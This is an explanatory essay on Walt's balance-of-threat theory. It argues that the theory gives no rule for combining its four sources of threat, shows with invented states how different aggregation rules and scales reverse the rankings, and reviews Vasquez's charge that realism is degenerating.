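# The missing aggregation rule in balance-of-threat theory

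## What is balance-of-threat theory, and what are its four sources of threat?

Balance-of-threat theory holds that states choose allies to counter whichever state threatens them most, which need not be the most powerful one. The American political scientist Stephen Walt introduced the theory in a 1985 article, "Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power", and developed it at length in his book *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He traced threat to four sources: aggregate power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and aggressive intentions.

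The theory belongs to realism, the school of international relations that starts from the fact that states have no government above them to protect them from one another, a condition realists call anarchy. Under anarchy, a state that fears another can arm itself or look for allies. Walt's theory is about alliances.

### The puzzle Walt started from

Kenneth Waltz, who taught Walt at Berkeley, had given the best-known answer in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which set out the modern form of balance-of-power theory. Waltz argued that states fear power itself. If one state grows much stronger than the rest, nothing prevents it from doing as it likes with them, so the others align against it. "Secondary states, if they are free to choose, flock to the weaker side", he wrote, in a passage that Walt quotes in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988). Waltz's reasons were that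 the stronger side is the one that endangers them and that the weaker side appreciates them more. He added that the weaker coalition must be able to muster enough strength to deter an attacker.

In the Fletcher Security Review interview *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), Walt recalled thinking that balance-of-power theory was right "as a first cut". But as a doctoral student working on alliances, he was bothered by how many coalitions had ended up vastly stronger than the state they opposed. *Testing theories of alliance formation* reports that in the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia dropped out and the United States joined, the Allied share rose to 51.7%. In the Second World War, American, British and Soviet defence spending together was roughly 4.5 times Germany's.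 Balance-of-power theory predicts that secondary states will join the weaker side, but many of the states in these coalitions were on the stronger side.

The Cold War fit balance-of-power theory even less well. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%. The United States also had a better navy and air force and a clear lead in deliverable atomic weapons. Walt reasoned that if states worried only about power, they should have allied against the United States. Instead, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan sided with it, while the Soviet Union's partners were mostly weak states in Eastern Europe and the developing world.

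The Cold War is also better evidence than the coalition against Hitler, because Waltz's claim is about states that are free to choose. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so the coalition's two largest members had little choice of side. Britain and France were not forced into their alliance with the United States in 1949.

Waltz may not have meant to predict who sides with whom. Christensen and Snyder pointed out in *Chain gangs and passed bucks* that his is a theory of the international system, meant to explain why wars recur and why balances of power keep forming. On that reading, one odd alliance proves little against him. But his sentence about flocking is plainly about states choosing sides, and the evidence against it is a pattern that ran through both world wars and four decades of Cold War.

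The anomaly persisted after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States no longer had a rival of comparable power, but Walt (2000) observed in *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"* that efforts to balance against it remained remarkably weak. He explained this by combining balance-of-threat theory with the theory of collective goods. Restraining a superpower is a collective good, meaning that everyone benefits from it but each state would rather leave it to others.

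### Balancing and bandwagoning

Walt used "alliance" for any arrangement for security cooperation between two or more sovereign states, with or without a signed treaty. Balancing means allying with others against the state that poses the main threat, while bandwagoning means allying with that state. A government may bandwagon out of fear, hoping the dangerous state will leave it alone, or out of greed, as Mussolini did when he declared war on France in June 1940. Germany had nearly beaten France by then, and he wanted a share of the spoils.

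If states usually balance, aggression provokes opposition, but if they usually bandwagon, each conquest makes the next one easier. Walt noted that empires in a bandwagoning world would form quickly and also fall apart quickly, since a small setback could start a wave of defections.

For much of the Cold War, American officials expected states to bandwagon with a threatening power rather than balance against it. In 1953 the National Security Council warned that allies who doubted American ability or will would be strongly tempted to turn neutral, and fear of such defections later helped to justify the war in Vietnam. Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* that the officials were wrong and that balancing is far more common, a conclusion he drew mainly from Middle Eastern diplomacy.

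Walt keeps Waltz's view that states prefer balancing, but argues that they balance against threats rather than power alone. Power is one of four sources of threat.

### Aggregate power

Aggregate power is a state's total stock of resources: its population, wealth, industry, technology and armed forces. The more of these a state has, the more harm it could do, whatever its location or intentions.

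Aggregate power has several measures that can give different results, although it looks like the easiest of the four sources to observe because governments publish the numbers. In the late 1980s, according to *Testing theories of alliance formation*, the United States and its allies led the Soviet Union and its allies by more than 3 to 1 in gross national product and by nearly 2 to 1 in population. They spent about 15% more on defence, but the two sides had roughly equal numbers of men under arms. Anyone who wants a single value for aggregate power therefore has to combine these measures before considering the other three sources.

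A state's great power usually leads others to ally against it, because a state that waits while a strong neighbour defeats the others one by one may have no allies left. But Walt thought power could also attract allies, since a state that can punish its enemies can also reward its friends. A very weak state may do better to join the strong one, because it would add little to a defensive coalition and would suffer badly if that coalition lost.

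### Proximity

A nearby state is more threatening than an equally strong one far away. *The balance of power*, from the American think tank Defense Priorities, gives the usual reason: the ability to project power diminishes with distance, which limits what a state can do abroad and what others fear from it. Fuel, food and ammunition must be transported to an army wherever it fights.

Proximity can be read from a map by checking whether two states share a border or how far apart they are, with some allowance for seas and mountains. Unlike aggregate power, it is a property of a pair of states. The Soviet Union's population was the same in relation to every other state, but the country was close to Turkey and far from Brazil. Walt's explanation of the Cold War relies heavily on proximity, because most of Eurasia was an ocean away from the United States, the stronger superpower, and next door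 to the Soviet Union.

The idea that neighbours become enemies goes back to Kautilya, the ancient Indian writer on statecraft, who advised a conqueror to count any king on his border as an enemy and the king on the far side of that enemy as a friend. If every ruler follows this advice, alliances form a chessboard pattern on the map.

However, a small, weak state bordering a great power may be so exposed that balancing against it looks suicidal. Finland, the standard example, accommodated the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War. Urho Kekkonen, its president for a quarter of a century, defended this policy by arguing that an ally of a distant great power would have to stand guard near the Russian frontier, would be the first country overrun, and would have no real say over war and peace.

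Iran was no less exposed in 1946, with Soviet troops still on its soil early that year, and it tried both accommodation and resistance. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, negotiated in Moscow, agreed to an oil deal, and in August invited three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. He dismissed them in October. The United States had promised him very little before then, and announced a modest sale of military equipment only afterwards. Walt took this as a sign that even a weak and exposed neighbour may balance without a firm guarantee from anyone. So, facing the same source of threat, one country accommodated and another resisted.

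### Offensive capability

Offensive capability is the ability to threaten another state's territory or independence without suffering losses the attacker cannot bear. Large mobile armies, long-range aircraft, and fleets that can carry troops or blockade a coast all add to it. Two states with equal populations and budgets may differ widely in offensive capability. One might spend its money on fortresses and coastal guns and the other on tank divisions, which would make the second more threatening to its neighbours.

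An observer would look at what kinds of forces a state buys, how it trains them and what its war plans assume. All of this is hard to interpret. A tank can lead an invasion or a counter-attack, and the value of any weapon to an attacker depends on terrain, technology and who would come to the victim's aid.

The German battle fleet before 1914 shows how such a capability can provoke balancing. Germany began building it in 1898. Britain, which had long avoided continental commitments, settled its differences with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, in large part because of the fleet. German leaders had hoped for the opposite effect. As late as February 1914, six months before Britain and Germany went to war, Foreign Secretary Gottlieb von Jagow assured his ambassador in London that Germany had not built its fleet for nothing and that the British would think hard before acting as France's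 protector.

States are more likely to bandwagon when an attacker could win quickly. Leopold III of Belgium defended his country's neutrality between the world wars by arguing that even a prompt ally's help would arrive only after the first blow, which might be decisive. Walt generalized from cases like this. He expected strong states to balance harder and weak states to bandwagon more often when attackers seem to have the advantage, which would produce tight blocs with few neutrals.

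### Aggressive intentions

The last source is what other governments believe a state wants. A state that seems content with its borders alarms them less than one that seems to want new ones or that calls for the overthrow of its neighbours' governments. In Walt's clearest illustration, two states are equally powerful but one seems more aggressive. That state is the greater threat and is more likely to drive others into alliance.

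Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when war broke out in 1914, described British policy in much the same terms. He later wrote that Britain had no objection in theory to a strong group dominating Europe so long as this brought stability and peace. Britain moved to the other side when the dominant power turned aggressive. A state can also be threatening mainly because of its intentions. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi had a small population and a modest army, but it still provoked economic sanctions from many countries and military action by the United States and France.

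In the Fletcher Security Review interview, Walt gave a more recent example. Sweden and Finland gave up their long-standing neutrality and joined NATO, although Russia is weaker than the Soviet Union was and Finland's distance from Russia had not changed. Walt argued that the difference was that Russia now seemed more dangerous and more willing to take risks. He thought the theory was holding up well on such evidence, but added that he was probably not its most objective judge.

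Aggressive intentions usually have a different effect from the other three sources of threat. Great power, closeness and strong offensive forces can each frighten a weak state into submission. Walt expected a reputation for aggression to produce balancing in most cases, because submission looks pointless if the aggressor will attack its friends anyway. The exception is a state whose aims others think they can soften. If it is behaving badly out of fear, conciliation may calm it.

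Governments infer intentions from speeches, official ideology, broken treaties and, above all, past conduct, and they make mistakes. Jawaharlal Nehru saw China as a fellow Asian country recently free of imperial interference and did not treat it as a pressing danger until India and China fought a war in 1962. Britain and France were slow to respond to Nazi Germany. Walt argues that events tend to correct such mistakes, as they did once Hitler's ultimate aims were beyond doubt. Even if he is right, the correction can come very late.

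### How the sources overlap, and how they differ in kind

Offensive capability depends partly on aggregate power, since a poor country with few people cannot field many armoured divisions. It also depends on distance, since an army that can cross a land border but not an ocean can attack only its neighbours. Walt still kept proximity separate. Many advantages for an attacker have nothing to do with geography, and neighbours will quarrel over their border even when neither could easily invade the other.

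Offensive forces also serve as evidence of intentions. When Walt explained why the Soviet Union frightened Western Europe, he listed its ideology and a military built for conquest. To a nervous neighbour, such a military confirms the hostile intentions that the ideology implies. A new tank division can therefore count three times, as part of the state's total strength, as a means of attack and as evidence of its plans. Anyone scoring the four sources separately would have to decide whether this repeated counting reflects the danger fairly or overstates it.

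Aggregate power, proximity and offensive capability are material, so an outsider can assess them by counting people, measuring distances and listing weapons. The fourth source, intentions, enters the theory as others perceive it, so one government can see a state as a threat while another sees it as a harmless trading partner. Governments can misjudge material strength too; many people still believed Britain was a superpower for a while after 1945. But counting can eventually settle a disagreement about power, and there is no comparable way to settle one about what a foreign leader wants.

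*Testing theories of alliance formation* states in its abstract that threats are "a function of power, geographic proximity, offensive capability, and perceived intentions". In mathematics, a function takes several inputs and returns one output by a definite procedure. Walt named the inputs and said whether each usually raises or lowers the threat, but not by how much. A powerful state is worrying, more so if it is near, still more if it has forces suited to conquest, and most of all if it seems to want to use them. In the Cold War, the United States was ahead on aggregate power, while the Soviet Union's neighbours saw it as ahead on the other three. Walt's explanation works only if those three together outweighed aggregate power.

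An aggregation rule is a stated procedure for combining the values of several factors into one overall level or ranking. For example, someone choosing between a cheap flat an hour from work and an expensive one round the corner cannot rank them until she decides how much extra rent she would pay to avoid the hour's travel. Walt gave no such rule for threat, and held that nobody could say in advance which of the four sources would matter most.

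## Did Walt say how to combine the four, and how much does the rule matter?

Walt addressed the question briefly in *The Origins of Alliances*, writing that "one cannot determine a priori" which source of threat will be most important "in any given case". *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, by the political scientists Legro and Moravcsik (1999), rightly quotes the remark as a concession. "A priori" here means before examining the case. Someone who knew all four values for every state in a region, but not what its governments had decided, could not work out from the theory whether nearness or hostile intentions would matter more.

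Walt could have meant several things by this. Perhaps each source has a fixed weight relative to the others that nobody has measured yet. Perhaps the weights change with circumstances, so that distance counts for less once a faraway rival has long-range bombers. The words "in any given case" suggest this reading, which would require a further rule for which circumstances change which weights. Or perhaps each government has its own weights, which historians would have to find in its cabinet papers. That would suit a theory in which perceived intentions matter. None of these readings would discredit the theory, but they require quite different work from anyone who wants to apply it to a new case.

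Elsewhere Walt wrote about threat as a single quantity. In *Exploring Alliance Formation*, the opening chapter of the same book, he asks how statesmen choose among potential threats when they look for outside support. He answers that power is "extremely important" but that the other three sources also affect "the level of threat". "Extremely important" is the closest he comes to a weight there, and it is hard to use because he does not grade the other sources. In an interview, the Yale Journal of International Affairs' *Balancing Threat*, he introduced the effects of the four sources with the phrase "other things being equal", but other things are seldom equal when a government decides whom to ally against.

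### What the theory has to compare

Late in *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt defined an imbalance of threat, the condition that sets off balancing in his theory. An imbalance exists when the most threatening state or coalition is "significantly more dangerous" than the next most threatening one. To identify these two, an analyst has to rank all the states and coalitions in a single order of threat.

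Ranking states by danger would not be enough, because of the word "significantly". To say that one state is significantly more dangerous than another, the analyst also needs to know how far apart they are on some overall measure of danger, and how large a gap counts as significant.

The definition also covers coalitions, so the factors have to be combined across members too. Populations and armies are easy to add up, but distances are not. Norway and Turkey bordered the Soviet Union, while most of NATO's power lay across the Atlantic, so NATO's distance from the Soviet Union could be that of its nearest member or its strongest. Similarly, a coalition could be considered as aggressive as its most aggressive member, or as the member that usually gets its way.

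Glenn Snyder (not the Snyder who wrote with Christensen) objected to the definition on other grounds in *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991). Walt's wording implies that threats are in balance when the two sides are equally dangerous, and Snyder thought it odd to call a defender "dangerous". He added that the word does not separate a side's resolve, its willingness to fight, from its capabilities.

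The complaint about calling defenders dangerous is partly about vocabulary, and a different word might answer it. The complaint about resolve is more serious. Two coalitions could rate as equally dangerous even though one has large forces it would hardly risk and the other has small forces it would certainly use. A government planning to attack one of them would want to know which was which. Snyder's point would therefore hold even with a good aggregation rule, because a single number for danger does not show what went into it.

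In a footnote to *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt granted that measuring the balance of threats would be difficult, but replied that measuring the balance of power is difficult too. His reply is partly fair, because Waltz's theory also depends on an overall judgment of who is strongest. However, some ingredients of power can be compared with each other, since a government can turn money into soldiers and knows roughly what they cost, but nobody can say how many kilometres of distance make up for a given amount of hostility.

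The footnote also treats the problem as one of measurement, which is only part of it. Another footnote in the same article explains that the Allies came together because they knew Germany, though ultimately less powerful, was "more dangerous" because of its aggressive actions. Few people would dispute that judgment of Hitler's Germany, but it involves weighing Germany's greater aggression against its lesser power. Better measurements of Germany's factories and Hitler's aims would not, by themselves, show how much additional aggression offsets a given shortfall in power.

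### What follows from direction alone

Walt did say that a higher level of each source usually makes a state more threatening. This is enough to rank two states when one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as high on every source and higher on at least one. Walt gives the example of two equally powerful states, one of which seems more aggressive. If the two are also equally near and equally well equipped for attack, the one that seems more aggressive dominates. Any rule in which threat rises with each source will rank that state first, so nobody has to choose a rule.

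Suppose the four sources of threat varied independently, with no ties. If we picked two states at random, the first would be higher on any one source half the time, and so higher on all four one time in sixteen. The same is true of the second, so one state would be higher on all four in one pair out of eight. In the other seven, knowing that each source increases threat would not tell us which state is more threatening.

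Balance-of-threat theory requires identifying the single most threatening state, which is harder still. With five candidates, the chance that one of them leads on all four sources is 1 in 125.

Real states do better than this because power and offensive capability tend to rise together. But there is no similar reason for powerful states to be nearby, or for nearby states to be aggressive. The Cold War, Walt's main example, was not a case of dominance by his own account, since the United States was ahead on power and the Soviet Union on the other three sources.

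### Three invented states

Suppose a small country looking for allies has three states to worry about. Its intelligence service has scored each state from 0 to 1 on each of the four sources of threat, and the scores are exactly right.

| State | Aggregate power | Proximity | Offensive capability | Aggressive intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
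| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

State A is a distant great power with formidable forces and no apparent aggressive intentions. State B is middling on all four factors. State C is a weak but very hostile neighbour. A ranks highest on power and offensive capability, followed by B and then C, but the order is reversed on proximity and intentions, so no state is more threatening than another on all four factors.

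The most familiar way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If the four weights are equal, this is the average. A averages 0.5125, B 0.5 and C 0.575, so C, the hostile neighbour, is the main threat, and the small country should ally with A or B against it.

The product rule multiplies the four scores, which gives 0.0152 for A, 0.0625 for B and 0.0486 for C. B is now the main threat, although it had the lowest average.

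A third analyst might look only at each state's highest score, on the view that a country needs just one overwhelming advantage to be dangerous. Under this maximum rule A scores 0.95, C 0.9 and B 0.5, so the distant great power comes first. (The maximum rule is also a little blunt about dominance. If two states share the same highest score, it ranks them level even when one is well ahead on everything else.)

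According to balance-of-threat theory, the small country will ally against the most threatening state. Here that could be C, B or A, even with the same perfect information.

Each of these rules is plausible. A weighted sum lets a high score on one source make up for a low score on another, which fits a state like Gaddafi's Libya, whose small population did not stop other governments from treating it as a threat. The product rule allows much less compensation, because a score near zero on any source brings the whole result near zero. That fits Canada's relations with the United States for most of the twentieth century. The United States was enormously powerful, right next door and well armed, so any average of the four sources would have given it a very high threat score for Canada. Canada still allied with it, and the obvious explanation is that Canadians did not think it meant to attack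 them.

Under a gate rule, either one source passing a fixed threshold settles the verdict, or a source must pass its threshold before the others count. Edward Grey's account of British policy reads like the second kind, since a dominant group's strength counted against it only once the group turned aggressive. If the small country required a score of at least 0.3 on intentions before considering anything else, A would drop out, however large its army. Of the remaining two, C would have the higher average. If the country instead ignored any state with less than 0.4 on power, C would drop out, and A would rank narrowly above B.

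The choice of rule also matters to a state that others fear. Walt described a country's grand strategy as a theory about how it can "cause" security for itself, and part of that is knowing which changes would make it look less threatening. Suppose that C wants to reassure its neighbours and can lower one of its scores by 0.1. Under the equal-weight average, every choice helps by the same small amount. Under the product rule, cutting its power from 0.2 to 0.1 would halve its total, while softening its intentions from 0.9 to 0.8 would reduce it by only a ninth. Under the maximum rule, neither would do anything, and C would have to become both friendlier and more distant before its score moved. (It can't do much about the distance.)

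### How far weights can change the ranking

Even someone who settles on a weighted sum still has to choose the weights. Putting all the weight on intentions gives the order C, B, A. Putting it all on power reverses the order to A, B, C, which is in effect the prediction of balance-of-power theory. So unless someone limits the weights, balance-of-threat theory includes its main rival as a special case.

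Much smaller changes in the weights can also alter the ranking. C leads when every source has a weight of 0.25. If power and offensive capability rise to 0.28 each, and proximity and intentions fall to 0.22 each, A takes the lead because its score rises to 0.556 while C's falls to 0.536. A historian is unlikely to find a diplomatic archive that reveals the weights precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

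Three states can stand in six possible orders. Weighted sums and products, with fairly ordinary weights, produce every one of them. (In a weighted product, the weights serve as exponents. An exponent above those of the other sources makes proportional changes in that source count for more.)

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, all weight on power | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.200 | A, B, C |
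| Sum, weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.500 | 0.510 | A, C, B |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.575 | C, A, B |
| Sum, all weight on intentions | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 | C, B, A |
| Product, equal exponents of 1 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 0.049 | B, C, A |
| Product, exponents 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.421 | 0.500 | 0.412 | B, A, C |

The weights in the table follow the order power, proximity, offensive capability, intentions.

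In the table, B comes first only under the products. A short proof shows that no set of non-negative weights can put B first in a weighted sum.

Imagine a state that is 45% A and 55% C, in the sense that each of its scores is 0.45 times A's score plus 0.55 times C's. Its scores would be:

- power: 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.5375
- proximity: 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.585
- offensive capability: 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.525
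- intentions: 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.54

All of these are above 0.5, so the mixture dominates B. The mixture's weighted sum is therefore higher than B's for any nonnegative weights that are not all zero.

But the mixture's weighted sum is also 0.45 times A's weighted sum plus 0.55 times C's, because adding and multiplying by fixed numbers can happen in either order. This makes it an average of A's and C's sums. If an average of two numbers is higher than B's sum, at least one of the two numbers must be higher too, so A or C always ranks above B.

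An analyst who chooses a weighted sum has therefore ruled out B as the main threat before choosing any weights. That might be right, since a government could reasonably think that a country with moderate strength, forces and ambitions, at a moderate distance, is less worrying than either extreme. But it could also think that B is the only one of the three with both the means and some desire to attack. The disagreement is about the form of the rule, so no set of weights in a sum can express the second view.

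The result depends on the exact scores. If B had scored 0.55 on everything instead of 0.5, a narrow range of weights would have put it first. B would also lose its lead under the product rule if C's power rose from 0.2 to 0.26.

### Why the scale matters as much as the weight

The proof may seem to clash with the table, since a product is a kind of combination too and B wins under it. Logarithms explain why there is no contradiction. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

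log(power × proximity × offence × intentions) = log(power) + log(proximity) + log(offence) + log(intentions)

Logarithms also preserve order, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. So if every score is above zero, ranking states by the product of their scores gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the scores' logarithms.

On the original scale, a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 is a loss of 0.1, and a drop from 1 to 0.5 is a loss of 0.5. On the logarithmic scale the two losses are equal, because each drop halves the score. Very low scores therefore reduce a state's total much more. A's 0.1 on intentions and C's 0.2 on power lower their totals sharply, while B has no very low score. The proof that B cannot come first applies to sums of the original scores, not to sums of their logarithms.

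A less drastic change of scale can also change the answer. Suppose the intelligence service scores intentions from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the other sources on a scale from 0 to 1. A's score on intentions becomes 0.05, B's 0.25 and C's 0.45. The totals are now 2.00 for A, 1.75 for B and 1.85 for C, so A has overtaken C even though nobody has learned anything new about the three states. Halving the scale has the same effect as halving the weight, so a statement such as "intentions count twice as much as power" has no definite meaning until someone has fixed both scales.

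Halving every state's score on one source halves every product, so the order of the products does not change. Their order can change, however, if the scale starts at a different number. Suppose the service adds 1 to every score, so that each source is scored from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. The differences between states and the order of the sums stay the same, but the products become 4.63 for A, 5.06 for B and 5.63 for C, and C is now first. Multiplying makes sense only if zero means none of the thing being measured. It is fairly clear what it means for a state to have no army, but much less clear what zero aggressiveness would be, or zero proximity on a planet of limited size.

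The rule needs a scale of threat. Some of the sources seem to have natural scales, such as kilometres for distance and dollars for national output, but these don't measure threat. Moving a hostile army from 200 kilometres away to 100 would alarm most governments far more than moving it from 5,000 to 4,900. In Walt's theory, threat rises as distance shrinks, but the theory doesn't specify how fast.

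The same difficulty affects power, where the numbers look most solid. An analyst who scores the two superpowers of 1950 by their shares of gross world product gives the United States 0.40 and the Soviet Union 0.135, a gap of 0.265. Another who scores each country relative to the leader gives them 1 and about 0.34, a gap of about 0.66. Both use the same figures, and neither has made a mistake. But if they also use the same weights, the Soviet Union's lead on the other three sources has to be two and a half times as large to overcome the wider gap.

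The choice of measure can decide whether there is a trade-off between the sources of threat. In the late 1980s the American-led bloc was far ahead of the Soviet-led bloc on output but only about level with it on men under arms. The Soviet side led on the other three sources, at least in the eyes of its neighbours. If power is measured by output, the American side leads on one source and trails on three, so ranking the two requires a rule. If power is measured by soldiers, the two sides are about level on power, and the Soviet side ranks as the greater threat by dominance, without any rule, because it leads on everything else.

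Walt did not use a single measure of power either. Legro and Moravcsik quote him as saying that "the most important source of power" in the Arab world was the ability to manipulate one's own image and those of one's rivals. He may well be right about Arab politics in the period he studied. But a country with a modest economy and army could score well on that measure, so aggregate power scores in his Middle Eastern cases might not be comparable to those in his European ones.

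It is also not always clear where one source of threat ends and another begins. Snyder noticed that writers who believed in balancing against power alone sometimes warned that a powerful state may develop aggressive intentions later. These writers were treating power partly as a predictor of intentions. A government that thinks this way should give power a high weight if its score for intentions covers only what a state wants now, and a lower weight if the score already includes what the state may want later.

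Walt's theory lacks a scale for each source, a weight for each source, and the form of the rule that combines them. A list of weights would not be enough to rank A, B and C, because someone would still have to say what the weights multiply and whether to add the results. The weights may look like the main gap because Walt's remark about not knowing which source will be most important seems to be about them. Legro and Moravcsik also put their objection in those terms, as the lack of an "a priori weighting", and made it part of a wider charge that the theory is indeterminate.

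### Low, medium and high

Scores like 0.95 and 0.2 are more precise than anyone's knowledge of real states. A more cautious analyst might score each source low, medium or high. These scores are ordinal, meaning that they show which of two scores is higher but not by how much. For intentions, this may be as much precision as anyone can justify. Most historians would agree that Germany was more aggressive under Hitler than under the Weimar Republic, but it would be odd to say that it was 3.5 times as aggressive.

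In these terms, A is high on power, low on proximity, high on offensive capability and low on intentions. C is the opposite on every source, and B is medium throughout. To add up the labels, the analyst has to turn them into numbers, usually 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. All three states then tie at 8.

But the labels low, medium and high only give an order, so the numbers 1, 2 and 5 or 1, 4 and 5 fit them as well as 1, 2 and 3 do. With 1, 2 and 5, A and C total 12 each and B totals 8, so B is the least threatening. With 1, 4 and 5, A and C still total 12, but B totals 16 and is the most threatening. The analyst knows the same things about the three states each time, so the ranking depends entirely on how big a step the analyst assumed between low and medium compared with the step between medium and high.

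Multiplying the scores does not help. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the products are 9 for A, 16 for B and 9 for C, so B comes first. With 1, 2 and 5, they are 25, 16 and 25, so B comes last. Someone who multiplies ones, twos and threes assumes that high is three times as much as low, which is a much stronger claim than saying that high is more than low.

Adding across sources also assumes that a step up in proximity is worth the same as a step up in intentions. This weights the sources equally, which is easy to miss because the analyst never wrote down any weights. Converting the scores to labels also loses information. C had a clearly higher average than A in the original scores, but their labels are mirror images of each other.

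Some methods use only the order of the states on each source. An analyst can check for dominance, but no state dominates another here. Another method is to count the sources on which each state leads, but in this example every pair of states is tied, because each state leads on two sources. (Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem limits what methods that combine rankings can achieve.) An analyst could also rank the sources by importance, compare states on the most important one, and turn to the next only to break ties. But Walt said nobody could know in advance which source is the most important.

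Gates also work with ordinal scores, since they depend only on whether a score reaches a certain level. The analyst still has to decide where to set them. A gate at "high on aggregate power" selects A, one at "high on aggressive intentions" selects C, and one that requires at least "medium" on every source selects B.

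## Why did critics call the theory indeterminate or degenerating, and what were the replies?

Critics have made two charges against Walt's theory that are easy to confuse. The first is that it is indeterminate, meaning that it does not make a definite prediction, partly because it assigns no weights to the sources of threat. The second, which exact weights would not answer, is that the theory is degenerating, meaning roughly that Walt changed an older theory only to absorb evidence against it.

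John Vasquez (1997) made the charge of degeneration in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*. The article reviews what realists had done with Waltz's claim that states balance against power, and never mentions weights. The American Political Science Review published it alongside replies from Waltz, Christensen and Snyder, Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman, Randall Schweller, and Walt.

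### Lakatos's test

Vasquez took his standard from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science. Karl Popper had argued that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that evidence can refute it. Lakatos replied that scientists can always save a theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting its terms. He thought this was sometimes acceptable and wanted to know when.

Two cases from astronomy show the difference. In the 1840s Uranus was off the course Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He worked out where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune very near that spot. Mercury's orbit was slightly off too, so he proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

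Lakatos called a change to a theory theoretically progressive if the new version predicts an unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation then confirms the prediction. A change that fails either test is degenerating. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune passed both tests, while his prediction of Vulcan was new but failed. If he had simply announced that Newton's laws did not apply to Uranus, he would have predicted nothing new. The odd orbit of Uranus could not itself count in favour of any of these ideas, because he already knew about it when he thought of them.

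Lakatos meant the test for a whole series of theories that share basic assumptions, as realist theories do. Vasquez thought it would settle nothing unless scholars applied it with specific indicators, so he listed four signs of degeneration:

- The revision mainly introduces new concepts or wording to explain away contrary evidence.
- It points to no new facts beyond the evidence that prompted it.
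- It has no new propositions that have passed a test.
- After several such revisions, the theories in the family contradict one another, which makes it much more likely that at least one of them will pass any given test.

Vasquez illustrated the contradictions with the claims that war is likely when one side is much stronger and that war is likely when the sides are about equal. A school that holds both can claim almost any war as support. He did not think anyone could prove that a research programme was degenerating, and he compared the judgment to a bet that scholars place with their own time and effort.

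### Vasquez's case against Walt

Waltz wrote that balance-of-power politics prevails wherever states live under anarchy and wish to survive. Vasquez treated this as one of the few unambiguous predictions in Waltz's theory. Walt concluded from Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 that states balance against threats rather than power. Vasquez thought this refuted Waltz, at least by Popper's standard, but Walt presented his theory as "a refinement of traditional balance of power theory".

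Vasquez thought "refinement" was the wrong word. For Waltz, and for Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, a government must guard against a stronger state whatever that state seems to want, because its aims may change. If governments tolerate strong states that seem friendly and ally against weaker ones that seem hostile, something in that reasoning is wrong. Vasquez complained that "balance of threat" hides this problem by sounding so much like "balance of power."

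Vasquez found all four signs of degeneration in Walt's revision. Walt had introduced a new concept to explain why states did not behave as Waltz expected. According to Vasquez, the concept pointed to no facts beyond that behaviour, so it added nothing testable. It also left realists with two accounts of balancing instead of one.

Having two accounts makes realism harder to disprove. Suppose that the strongest state and the most threatening state are different, and that a government has to side with one against the other. Opposing the strongest would confirm Waltz's account, while opposing the most threatening would confirm Walt's. Before Walt wrote, siding with the strongest would have counted against realism, but now neither choice does. Vasquez compared this to a bet on the terms "heads, I win; tails, you lose".

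Other realists had explained further outcomes. Schweller argued that states bandwagon more often than they balance, and presented this view as a truer form of realism. Christensen and Snyder explained why states sometimes leave a dangerous rival for others to deal with. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that most European states between 1648 and 1945 had not responded to serious threats by balancing. The Elmans replied in 1995 that hiding, bandwagoning, expansion and preventive war are all compatible with realist assumptions. They also suggested broadening the definition of threat to include a ruler's rivals at home. Under that definition, a ruler who joined a dangerous foreign power to survive a domestic challenge would count as balancing.

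Vasquez's argument does not depend on weights. Even if Walt had published an exact formula for threat, the government's behavior in the example would still confirm one realist theory or the other.

However, Vasquez's argument is about realism as a school. Walt's own theory is undermined if governments regularly side with the most threatening state against the strongest, even though that behavior would support Waltz. Vasquez accepted that evidence could refute any single version of realism, but he complained that another version would then take its place. He added that Walt and the others were not doing bad scholarship, and that each was solving puzzles in the way realists are trained to.

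He was probably too harsh about the lack of new facts. Walt's puzzle was about the coalitions of the two world wars and the Cold War, so the Middle Eastern alliances can count as a further test, and by Walt's reckoning the theory passed it. Walt also made claims that go beyond the puzzle, such as that blocs tighten when attackers seem to have the advantage. The theory was therefore more than a change of label. But the Middle Eastern test was much weaker than the prediction of Neptune, because Walt could already know how those alliances had turned out, and he judged for himself who was threatening whom.

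### The replies of 1997

One of Walt's three objections in *The Progressive Power of Realism* (1997) was that contemporary historians and philosophers of science have largely rejected Lakatos's model of scientific progress. Even if they have, one can still distrust a theory whose supporters adjust it after every failure. Vasquez also used Lakatos's criteria because realists themselves accepted them. The Elmans had cited Lakatos in 1995 for the principle that only a better theory can displace an existing one. Vasquez answered that this principle favours whichever theory is already dominant, especially in a field that ignores the alternatives.

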